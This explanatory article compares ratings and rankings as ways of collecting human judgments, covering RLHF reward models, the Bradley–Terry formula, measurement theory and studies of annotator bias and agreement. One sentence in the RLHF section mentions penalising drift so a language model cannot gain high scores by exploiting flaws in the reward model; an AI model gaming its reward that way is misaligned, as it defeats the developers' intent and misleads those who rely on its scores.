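# Which Human Judgment Biases Does Ranking Remove, and Which Does It Keep?

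## Ratings, rankings and biased judgments

People can report how good they find something by rating it with a number or by ranking it above or below something else. Psychologists have measured attitudes with both methods since the 1920s and 1930s, and AI companies now use both to learn which chatbot responses people like. Human judgments contain systematic errors, some of which distort the scores but not the order of the items, while others distort both.

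Suppose an annotator, someone a company pays or asks to judge AI responses, reads two chatbot summaries of a news article about parrots. She first scores each on its own from 1 to 7, giving summary A a 6 and summary B a 5. Then she sees the two side by side, has to say which is better, and picks A. She may be a generous marker who gives everything a point more than her colleagues would, or she may have favored A for its confident tone even though it gets the article wrong. Roughly, choosing between the summaries removes the errors in her scores that cannot change which one comes out ahead.

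The example follows a procedure OpenAI used in training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The annotators, a team of about 40 contractors, scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then ranked all the responses to the same prompt.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that scoring responses and choosing between them often gave different results. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as a permitted answer. They then converted the scores into implied choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a win for the first response. In 500 human comparisons, the implied choice differed from the actual choice about 59% of the time. In most of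 these mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, which is about a third of those where both produced a winner.

That figure probably overstates the method's effect, because people also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's choices with the verdict of three others and found only 62.7% agreement, with half credit when just one side called a tie. We also can't tell from a reversal which of the two judgments was wrong.

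### Three ways to collect a judgment

A rating is a number given to one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a two-point rating scale. Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons (*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, 2026), and they are still the default way to collect feedback in most applications, according to *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026).

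A pairwise choice is a judgment of which of two items is better, with or without a tie option. On LM Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard, users see two responses to a prompt and say which is better, and the site ranks models from their answers (*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026). Some pairwise choices look like ratings because the annotator records a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and of an eight-point version without a tie. The number compares the two responses and does not score either one separately. Developers who collect such grades often keep only the winner for training and discard how strongly the annotator preferred it.

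A full ranking is one ordering of three or more items from best to worst, made in a single task. An ordering of *n* items implies a winner for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise choices and ranking nine gives 36. These implied choices differ from separately collected ones in one respect, which is that they are always transitive. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C.

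A full ranking is always transitive. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C, and she cannot report otherwise. In separate pairwise choices, she can still pick C over A, as Jansen and Schulze (2023) point out in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*. Without ties, the three pairwise choices among three items have eight possible outcomes. Six match the six possible orderings of the items. The other two are cycles, in which each item beats one rival and loses to the other, and a ranking cannot express them.

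*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier analyses of human and animal choices in which violations of transitivity, such as cycles, were relatively rare. It adds that cycles may arise when different motives affect choices in the same test. For example, an annotator might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

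A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. Suppose one annotator ranks three items A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

The same applies when a language model, called an LLM judge, does the annotator's job. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows a model every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and with randomly drawn letters as labels, and counts how often each item beats the other. A single ordering need not fit these counts.

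Full rankings will look more consistent than separate pairwise choices, even if the same annotators made both and had the same doubts, because the ranking format itself creates some of the consistency. The pairs implied by a ranking are also less informative than their number suggests, because hastily placing one response affects every pair that contains it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

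Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such comparisons into a training signal for chatbots. It became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes methods that reward a model for answers a computer can check. Lambert divides RLHF into three steps, which InstructGPT illustrates.

First, developers need a language model that can follow instructions at all. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which was trained on a broad range of internet text, and trained it further on responses their contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts.

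Second, they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. The reward model gives each response a score, which then guides the language model's training. In the InstructGPT project, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. When they first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the data that do not hold elsewhere. This happened because pairs from the same ranking were too closely related to count as separate evidence. The researchers solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

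Third, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the score when the language model drifted far from its starting point, to keep it from getting high scores through flaws in the reward model.

The second step contains a puzzle. Annotators said only which response was better, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one item grows with the gap between two hidden scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

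P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 annotators should pick A and 27 B. If the scores were equal, the split would be 50 to 50. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1.

Training runs this calculation in reverse, from the annotators' choices to the scores. The reward model's scores are inaccurate at first. For each pair, the model predicts how likely each response was to win, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual winner. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Each adjustment moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss, and an unlikely choice changes them more than a likely one. After many thousands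 of pairs, the scores settle at values that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

This procedure never compares the scores with quality itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. If annotators regularly pick the worse of two responses, the reward model will learn to score the worse one higher, and it will still count as accurate because its accuracy is measured only against the annotators' choices.

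According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on this kind of training, almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps any ratings separately. LLM judges now supply much of the feedback. Academic studies find that their comparisons work about as well for training as human ones, although Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

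### Random error and systematic distortion

Annotators make both random and biased errors, and collecting more judgments reduces only the random ones. Random errors don't consistently push ratings up or down. They happen when an annotator is tired, misreads a line, or hesitates between a 5 and a 6 and happens to choose the 6. If single ratings scatter around the right value by about one point, the average of 100 independent ratings scatters by about a tenth of a point.

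A distortion is a systematic gap between a person's reported judgment and the standard it is meant to reflect. Responses A and B from the earlier example have scores of 2 and 1. With ten annotators, A might easily get five votes or nine, but with a thousand, its share will be close to 73%. If something in B misleads every annotator and adds a full point to its apparent quality, the two responses seem equally good, and adding annotators brings A's share closer to 50% instead of the correct 73%.

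The two kinds are harder to tell apart in real data than the definitions suggest. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had scored the same material more than once. One had given scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an identical exchange, in which a user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers its help. The case is extreme, and it is one of 44 that the researchers examined because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Still, the variation looks like pure noise, which should average out.

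In a second dataset, however, where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets also consist of ratings, so the figures do not carry over directly to pairwise choices. They still weaken the assumption that unstable answers cancel out in a large enough sample.

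### What counts as a distortion

We can call a judgment distorted only if we know what it should have been. Four kinds of standard can establish this, some more firmly than others.

A checkable fact is the firmest basis for calling a judgment wrong. If the article says that parrots can understand numbers up to six and summary A says eight, an annotator who rates A as the more accurate summary is wrong, whatever her reasons.

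OpenAI told annotators to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each term. A stated criterion like this applies only to the task it was written for. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A very helpful response with a small falsehood could properly rank at the top in one phase and lower in the other.

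When researchers have neither a fact nor a written criterion to check a judgment against, they can still check whether it is consistent. The same person should give roughly the same answer a week later, or when the two responses swap places on the screen. If the answer changes, something other than the responses affected the judgment, though the test doesn't show which of the two answers to discard. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else.

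The last standard is reflection, meaning what the person would endorse after considering both of her judgments. People often have this standard in mind when they call a preference irrational, and it is the hardest to apply. In the same study, a chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and one annotator rated that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive. On reflection, she might settle on one reading, or she might realize that she never had a settled view.

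A real difference in taste passes all of these tests. In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Readers who disagree have made no error for a researcher to correct. Such disagreements are common in the data that companies train on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labeled preference datasets by cause and found that most came from underspecified prompts, differences over the style of a response, and similar sources, rather than from simple noise. A standard reward model cannot distinguish these disagreements from noise. If half the annotators love a playful answer and half dislike it, the votes split 50 to 50, just as they would if everyone had flipped a coin.

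Whether a preference is a taste or a distortion can therefore depend on the task. A reader is free to prefer long, detailed answers, but an annotator who favors long answers under OpenAI's instructions, which asked for responses that were not "overly long or rambling", has departed from the standard she agreed to apply.

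## A test for whether ordering cancels a distortion

Suppose two items, A and B, should have the values v(A) and v(B) under the chosen standard, but the person's judgment is actually guided by the values d(A) and d(B). A distortion survives ranking if it can produce a pair in which v(A) is greater than v(B) but d(A) is less than d(B). Even a small error can do this, since adding a tenth of a point to one item can put it above another with a nearly equal score. Halving every score is a large change, but it reverses no pair.

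A distortion may change all overall values by the same rule, favor a particular item, alter one component of the value, or depend on which other items are shown. Most of the examples below reuse the two parrot summaries, with true values of 6 for A and 5 for B, and leave out random error unless stated otherwise.

### One rule for every item

Suppose an annotator turns a summary's value v into the score f(v) = 3 + 0.5v. Summary A's 6 stays a 6, and B's 5 becomes 5.5. The gap between them halves, but A still scores higher. Every strictly increasing function preserves the order, because f(v(A)) is greater than f(v(B)) whenever v(A) is greater than v(B). Such a function is called an order-preserving transformation.

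In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) used this idea to classify scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. Temperatures can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit because the conversion keeps equal differences equal. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order has meaning, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists relied on were ordinal.

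He also pointed out that such transformations leave the median item in place but can move the mean. A distortion can therefore reverse a ranking by average score without changing any reader's own ranking. Suppose three readers' values for A are 5, 5 and 5, and their values for B are 2, 4 and 8. A has the higher mean, 5 against about 4.7. If every reader reports the square of the value, B has the higher mean, 28 against 25. A still has the higher median, 25 against 16, and two of the three readers still put A first.

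Every distortion that ranking removes is a strictly increasing function of the true values. Luce and Narens (1981), in *Axiomatic Measurement Theory*, report a theorem from *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz et al., 1971) that if two sets of numbers represent the same ordering, some strictly increasing function turns one set into the other. The theorem applies whenever the true and distorted values put the items in the same order. Suppose three items have true values of 6, 5 and 2 and distorted values of 9, 4 and 3. No simple formula connects them, but a function that sends 6 to 9, 5 to 4 and 2 to 3 is strictly increasing, so the distortion does not change the order.

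The theorem applies only where an ordering exists. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require the judgments to be transitive and to cover every pair. A full ranking always meets both requirements, but separate pairwise choices can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

When British examination boards wanted to check one exam against another, they used to have examiners judge each script against an internal standard. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes the method that replaced this, in which the same teams compare two scripts directly and say which shows evidence of higher value. This gets around differences in examiners' standards, because an examiner who is severe with everyone can still pick the better script.

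### When the two items get different functions

This protection depends on the same function applying to both items when they are compared. Suppose summary A has a true value of 6 and summary B has a true value of 5. If a strict reader scores A at 6 and a generous reader who adds 1.5 points to everything scores B at 6.5, B comes out ahead. Each reader's function is strictly increasing, but the order reverses because the two scores come from different functions. A single annotator can cause the same problem if she scores B in the morning and has become stricter by the time she scores A in the afternoon. If she compares the summaries side by side, she applies the same standard to both.

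Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, studied this situation in its most general form. Each item *i* has a true value x_i, and each reviewer *j* gives it the score f_j(x_i). The function f_j is unknown and can be any strictly increasing function, even one chosen by an adversary. For example, one reviewer's scores of 0.2 and 0.3 may mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9, respectively.

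Wang and Shah proved that reviewers' scores can be useful beyond their order even if the functions could be anything, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. In their simplest example, two reviewers each score one of two papers, with chance deciding who gets which. Neither reviewer has anything to rank, so a method that uses only rankings amounts to a random guess and is right half the time. Choosing the paper with the higher score does no better in the worst case. Suppose all true values lie between 0 and 1, the strict reviewer reports them unchanged, and the lenient one adds 1. The lenient reviewer's paper then always gets chosen, and it is the better paper half the time. Wang and Shah showed that every fixed rule has such a worst case.

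A rule that uses chance can beat guessing, whatever the functions are. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = g / (1 + g) and g is the gap between the two scores.

The rule is more likely to choose the higher-scoring paper when the gap between the scores is larger. Suppose the better paper has a true value of 0.8, the other has a true value of 0.3, and the lenient reviewer adds 1 point. If that reviewer gets the worse paper, the better paper scores 0.8 and the worse one scores 1.3. With this gap of 0.5, the rule picks the better paper with probability 1/3. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the gap of 1.5 raises that probability to 0.8. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule picks the better paper about 57% of the time. It does better than chance because the gap is wider when the better paper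 has the higher score.

With more reviewers, comparing means or medians still fails in the worst case, but a method that pairs the reviewers, applies the random rule to each pair and takes a majority vote beats guessing. Wang and Shah also extended the result to longer rankings, where each reviewer scores two items and some neighboring items remain unordered. If every true ranking is equally likely, a method that uses the scores to order those neighbors recovers the whole ranking more often than any method that uses only the orderings.

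The gain can be small. In a simulation with two reviewers, this rule made about 25% fewer errors than random guessing when both reported true values, and about 9% fewer when one of them added a point. Always trusting the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and done no better than guessing in the second. Wang and Shah also limit their result to careful work such as peer review. In quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often easier to give. According to *The Benefits of Diversity*, most published findings favor comparisons, and Wang and Shah's is the only known work that argues the opposite.

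Their theorem is compatible with the test. If one reviewer judges both papers, her function cannot reverse their order, so her ranking is enough. The scores help when nobody has compared the papers directly, so discarding the scores removes the distortion but also loses some information.

### Ceilings and coarse scales

A scale that stops at 7 can also hide an order without reversing it. Suppose an annotator thinks two excellent responses deserve an 8 and a 9. Both get a 7, because the function is flat above 7 and so is not strictly increasing. If she has to choose between them, she can still pick the better one. *The Benefits of Diversity* raises this problem for recommender systems, where the order among the top 1% of items needs to be accurate but all of them may have the maximum score.

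Rounding also creates ties lower down, since 5.6 and 6.4 both become 6. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review*, cite an analysis of reviews for NeurIPS 2016, a large AI conference. Reviewers gave equal scores to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they scored, and ties were even more common among the top and middle papers. Liu and colleagues use each reviewer's ranking to separate tied scores, so three reviewers' scores of 6 for a paper might become 6.27, 6.18 and 6.48. On reviews from another conference, ICLR 2017, this produced about 30% less ranking error than the best alternative they tested.

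Ratings from people with different cutoffs can recover some of the information that a ranking gives, but this takes many raters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) considers users who can only give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. All users agree on the order of the items, but each gives a thumbs-up to everything above a personal threshold. A user's ratings separate two items only if her threshold falls between them. If the items have values of 0.60 and 0.55 and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one user in 20 will tell them apart, and nobody knows in advance which user that is.

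The number of users needed for a nearly perfect ranking of *n* items grows with *n*², while the number of direct comparisons needed grows only with *n* log *n*. Ignoring constant factors, ranking 100 items takes 10,000 users or several hundred comparisons. The model contains no random error or disagreement about the order, so the whole difference comes from the coarse scale.

Ranking can break these ties only if the person perceives a difference that the scale can't record. If both responses seem perfect to her, she has to guess when forced to choose.

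### A bonus for one item

An item-specific bias raises or lowers one item more than another because of a feature such as its length. Write b(A) and b(B) for the amounts it adds, so that the person compares v(A) + b(A) with v(B) + b(B). If A is truly better, B overtakes it when v(B) + b(B) is greater than v(A) + b(A). Rearranging gives the condition

b(B) − b(A) > v(A) − v(B).

If A has a value of 6 and B a value of 5, a bonus of 1.5 puts B ahead, 6.5 to 6. A bonus of 1 creates a tie, and a bonus of 0.8 leaves B behind. If A also gets a bonus of 1, B's 1.5 is no longer enough, because the order reverses only when B's bonus exceeds A's by more than the gap between their values. Close pairs are therefore the easiest to reverse, and they are also the pairs for which developers most need careful judgments.

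When people make random errors, a bonus too small to reverse the order still makes them choose A less often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.8 for B shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.2 and cuts A's share of the choices from 73% to 55%. A bonus of 1.5 cuts A's share to 38%. A majority vote among enough annotators would still get the order right with the smaller bonus, but not with the larger one.

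An order-preserving transformation can also make a bonus more likely to reverse a pair. If an annotator first compresses the true values with f(v) = 3 + 0.5v, summaries A and B score 6 and 5.5. A bonus of 0.8 then raises B to 6.3 and reverses the pair, although the same bonus was harmless without the compression. If the annotator adds the bonus before compressing, the scores are 6 and 5.9, and A stays ahead. Two distortions that each preserve a pair's order can therefore reverse it when combined.

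If every item gets the same bonus, the bonuses cancel. An annotator who loves parrots might add two points to any answer about them. If answers A and B are both about parrots, 6 against 5 becomes 8 against 7, and A still wins. A shared bonus doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry model either, because the model uses only the difference between two scores. Choices therefore don't determine where zero is on the scale. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) sets it by convention for this and related models, requiring the scores to sum to zero.

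This cancellation works only within a single prompt. If the annotator compared an answer about parrots with an answer about tax law, only one answer would get the two points, which could reverse the order. AI developers usually avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt.

That practice also cancels real differences in importance between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. One model avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other is better by 0.2 units on each of the remaining two prompts. Counting wins favors the second model two to one, although the first is far more valuable overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model people would most prefer, because the same wins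 and losses can occur when different models are preferred.

They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and said it took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with about 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. This suggests the amounts are not just noise, although willingness to pay can also be distorted.

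### A distortion of one component

People often judge an item by combining several qualities. Suppose the standard adds accuracy and clarity with equal weight. Response A scores 6 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, for a total of 8. Response B scores 3 and 4, for a total of 7. An annotator who counts clarity double gives A 6 + 4 = 10 and B 3 + 8 = 11, and so ranks the worse response first.

Doubling the clarity score is a strictly increasing function of clarity, but the ranking depends on the total. A third response with 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity has the same true total as A, 8, but its distorted total is 14 and A's is 10. The distorted total is therefore not a function of the true total, so by the theorem from Krantz and colleagues, the distortion must change the order of some items.

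Whether distorting one component reverses a pair depends on which item leads on each component and by how much. If A leads B by three points in accuracy and trails by two in clarity, an annotator who multiplies clarity by *k* ranks B first when 2*k* > 3, or *k* > 1.5. Multiplying by 1.4 leaves this pair in order but reverses others in which the two leads are closer in size. If A were better in both accuracy and clarity, no strictly increasing distortion of either component could put B ahead, because A would still score higher on both.

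Luce and Narens's theorem covers orderings of two-part items that meet certain consistency conditions, one of which is that more accuracy must be better at every level of clarity. For such orderings, each component can be given its own scale so that the sums reproduce the order. Once the zero points are set, the scales can be changed only by multiplying both by the same positive number, so the ordering fixes the size of one scale relative to the other. Doubling both accuracy and clarity gives 16 against 14 and keeps A first, while doubling clarity alone describes a person with different preferences.

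For a single pair, we can also write a component distortion as a bonus for each item. Doubling clarity adds 2 to A and 4 to B, and the difference of 2 exceeds the true gap of 1. The component description is more useful because it lets us predict which other items will gain.

People may treat a chance as larger or smaller than it is (probability weighting) and count a loss for more than an equal gain (loss aversion). Both biases act on components before people combine them, so either can remain after ranking.

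### A distortion that depends on what else is shown

So far, each item has had one distorted value, but that value can change with the other items shown. Suppose B gains 1.5 points whenever an annotator also sees a third response, C, that makes B look good. If she sees only A and B, she values them at 6 and 5 and ranks A first. If she also sees C, B's value rises to 6.5 and she ranks it above A. We can still apply the condition for an item-specific bias within each set, but the result for one set does not carry over to the next. Ranking does not generally protect against this distortion, because every ranking involves some set of items.

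The set can affect random error too. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people hear one of several sounds and identify which one it was. A standard model from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone treats each sound's perceived value as varying around an average. The estimated spread is about three times as large with seven possible sounds as with two, so the variation can't come from the sound alone.

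Ratings have the same problem, even when people score one item at a time. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites a finding that performing one place later in a figure skating competition raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In the paper's model, a score depends on the item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items seen so far, plus random error. At any given position, a better rank leads to a higher score.

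One scoring rule that fits this model divides the item's rank so far, counted from the worst, by its position plus one. Suppose four items with true values of 6, 3, 4 and 5 appear in that order. The first item has no earlier items to be compared with, so it gets 1/2. The second is the worst so far and gets 1/3, the third is second from the worst and gets 2/4, and the last is third from the worst and gets 3/5. The item worth 5 scores higher than the item worth 6 because the item worth 6 came first.

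Sorting these scores does not recover the true order, but someone who knows the rule and the sequence can reconstruct that order. The second score shows that the 3 belongs below the 6, the third that the 4 belongs between them, and the fourth that the 5 belongs between the 4 and the 6. Wang and Pananjady's correction works similarly, inserting each new item among the earlier ones while allowing for random error. It often outperformed sorting the reported scores in simulations and on data from online workers.

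## Personal use of the rating scale

Two people can agree about which chatbot response is better and still give the responses different numbers. One scores them 6 and 5, and the other, who saves high marks for exceptional work, scores them 4 and 3. The standard here is the rater's own opinion of the items, so a rating is distorted when it also reflects her habits with numbers. When she compares two items at one time, the same habits apply to both, so they can't reverse her preference.

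### Harshness, narrow ranges and bunching

Harshness is the easiest habit to describe mathematically. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) analyzes human and LLM ratings of summaries with a Rasch model, which separates the quality of an item from the severity of the rater. For a given rater and summary, the model looks at two neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, and gives the logarithm of the odds of the higher one as

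θ − ρ − δ − τ.

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of reaching the higher of the two scores. Suppose two summaries have qualities of 1 and 0, and δ and τ are zero. With a rater of severity 0, the odds of the higher score are 2.7 to 1 for the better summary and 1 to 1 for the other. With a rater of severity 1, they fall to 1 to 1 and 0.37 to 1. The odds for the better summary are still 2.7 times as high, because ρ cancels when we subtract one summary's log odds from the other's.

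Some people use only part of the scale. This doesn't change how they order the items, but their opinions count for less when a researcher averages several people's scores. Suppose one expert scores two paintings 5 and 1, while two others score them 3 and 4. The first painting has the higher average, 3.67 against 3, although two of the three experts prefer the second. The first expert's extra weight is justified if she feels unusually strongly about these paintings, but not if she always uses extreme numbers. Asking each expert to choose a painting instead counts all three equally, which removes the effect of scoring habits but also any real difference in how strongly the experts feel.

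Ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. About 80% of the human ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above 4 on a 7-point scale, and many were 7. As a result, 40.8% of the pairs had equal ratings. A direct choice can break such ties. When people chose between the same responses, they called only 30.9% of the pairs equal.

LLM judges also have their own ways of using a rating scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied Rasch models to nine language models that had labeled hate speech, and found that they differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. Both differences would cancel when a single model compares two comments. The models also differed from people in how they responded to the identity of the group a comment targeted. That difference can favor one comment over another, so it can remain in a comparison.

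### Standards that drift

A rater's own standard can also drift while she works. Wang and Pananjady showed online workers ten circles one at a time and asked them to rate the size of each relative to all ten, from 1 for the smallest 10% to 10 for the largest 10%. One group of 25 workers saw the five smallest circles and then the five largest, while another 25 saw the five largest twice. The first group gave the five largest circles an average rating of 8.99. The second group gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second time.

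Some of this shift is reasonable, since the workers had to judge each circle against others they had not yet seen. But it also led them to give scores that contradicted what they knew. In another experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles, then the three largest, then the second smallest. Wang and Pananjady then asked whether the first or the last circle was larger. Twenty-five workers correctly chose the last, but 16 of them had scored the pair incorrectly. The large circles in between had apparently made the last one seem small.

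The other half misremembered which circle was larger, even though the sizes were different enough for workers to tell apart easily if they had seen the circles together. Asking for a comparison therefore does not help much if the person has to make it from memory. Drift cancels most reliably when the rater sees both items at the same time.

Researchers can also reduce the effect of drift in an annotator's ratings by putting items in random order. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, one annotator labeled 5.6% of the items from 2026 "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Because the order was random, this change affected different groups of items about equally, so it distorted comparisons between the groups less than the percentages themselves. However, random order only balances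 drift across many items. It doesn't correct the comparison between two particular items that an annotator scores on different days.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

If choices avoid these problems, people should agree more when they choose than when they rate. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having the same people judge the same items both ways. The judges were 15 specialists in Chinese painting, divided into three panels of five. One panel judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, another judged 50 landscapes, and the third judged 50 figure paintings.

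Each expert scored every painting in her category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, she compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. Altogether, the experts gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 pairwise choices.

The experts used the rating scale very differently from one another, even though they had all studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The panels judged different paintings, so personal habit may not explain all of these differences.

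Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0, when the experts' rankings show no overall agreement, to 1, when they are identical. To calculate W, we first add up the ranks each painting receives. If three experts rank three paintings identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9. If their rankings cancel out, every total is 6. If two experts rank the paintings A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, the totals are 4, 5 and 9. These differ from the average of 6 by 2, 1 and 3, and the squares of the differences add up to 14. Perfect agreement would give 18, so W is 14/18, or about 0.78.

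Agreement, measured by W, averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. Choices produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality, and the difference in the remaining one was negligible. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

Harshness cannot explain this gap, because Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's scores into a ranking before they calculated W. A strict expert and a generous one would agree perfectly if they put the paintings in the same order. Using a narrow or wide range of scores makes no difference either, unless it creates ties. The lower figure for ratings must have another cause, such as random error, drift, or the many ties that arise when 50 paintings share five scores.

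The experts also made far more choices than ratings. Each expert scored a painting once on each quality but compared it with others about 24 times. Zhao and colleagues used Elo, a method developed for rating chess players, to turn the choices into a ranking. Combining so many judgments averages out some random error. To compare individual judgments, the researchers also converted the scores into choices for the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly and 28.7% when their choices were inferred from their scores. The additional judgments therefore do not explain the whole advantage of choosing, but collecting them took longer. The experts spent about 108 hours choosing and 7 hours rating.

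The experts always rated the paintings before choosing between them, so they already knew the paintings when they started choosing, which may have helped them agree. They also had personal habits in calling ties. Some never did, while one called a tie for about a quarter of the pairs.

The study shows that choices increased agreement, but it can't show that the choices were free of shared bias. If all five experts on a panel gave too much credit to paintings that resembled a famous master's work, that error would raise W. This is plausible because all 15 experts came from fine-arts academies and may have learned similar preferences. The experts may also have shared a bias toward the painting labeled A. Every expert chose it more often than the one labeled B, between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Either the better painting was more often A, or something about the presentation drew the experts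 to A. In the second case, they would have agreed more if all five on a panel saw the same painting as A.

### Is a choice just two ratings compared?

If a person chooses between two items by silently scoring both and picking the higher score, asking for a choice should produce the same errors as asking for two scores and comparing them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to enter a number for every item or to choose between items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted a tie as half an error.

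| Task | Errors in direct choices | Errors in converted scores | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| People's ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
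| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The first five tasks had correct answers. For search results and taglines, the figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other, so they have the same limitation as Kendall's W. Direct choices did better on every task and took less time.

The difference was largest for distances between American cities, where the workers' scores ordered pairs correctly barely more often than chance. If we assume that the two items in every pair differed by the same amount and that errors followed a bell curve, we can estimate that direct choices contained about 40% less noise than scores for circles and about 90% less for distances.

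Ties probably explain some of the difference, since the tie counts as half an error when a worker finds five spelling mistakes in each of two paragraphs, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) left out pairs with equal ratings and still found, with only eight participants, that direct comparisons produced more agreement, both among participants and with the dataset's own scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) also found more agreement when annotators saw translations side by side.

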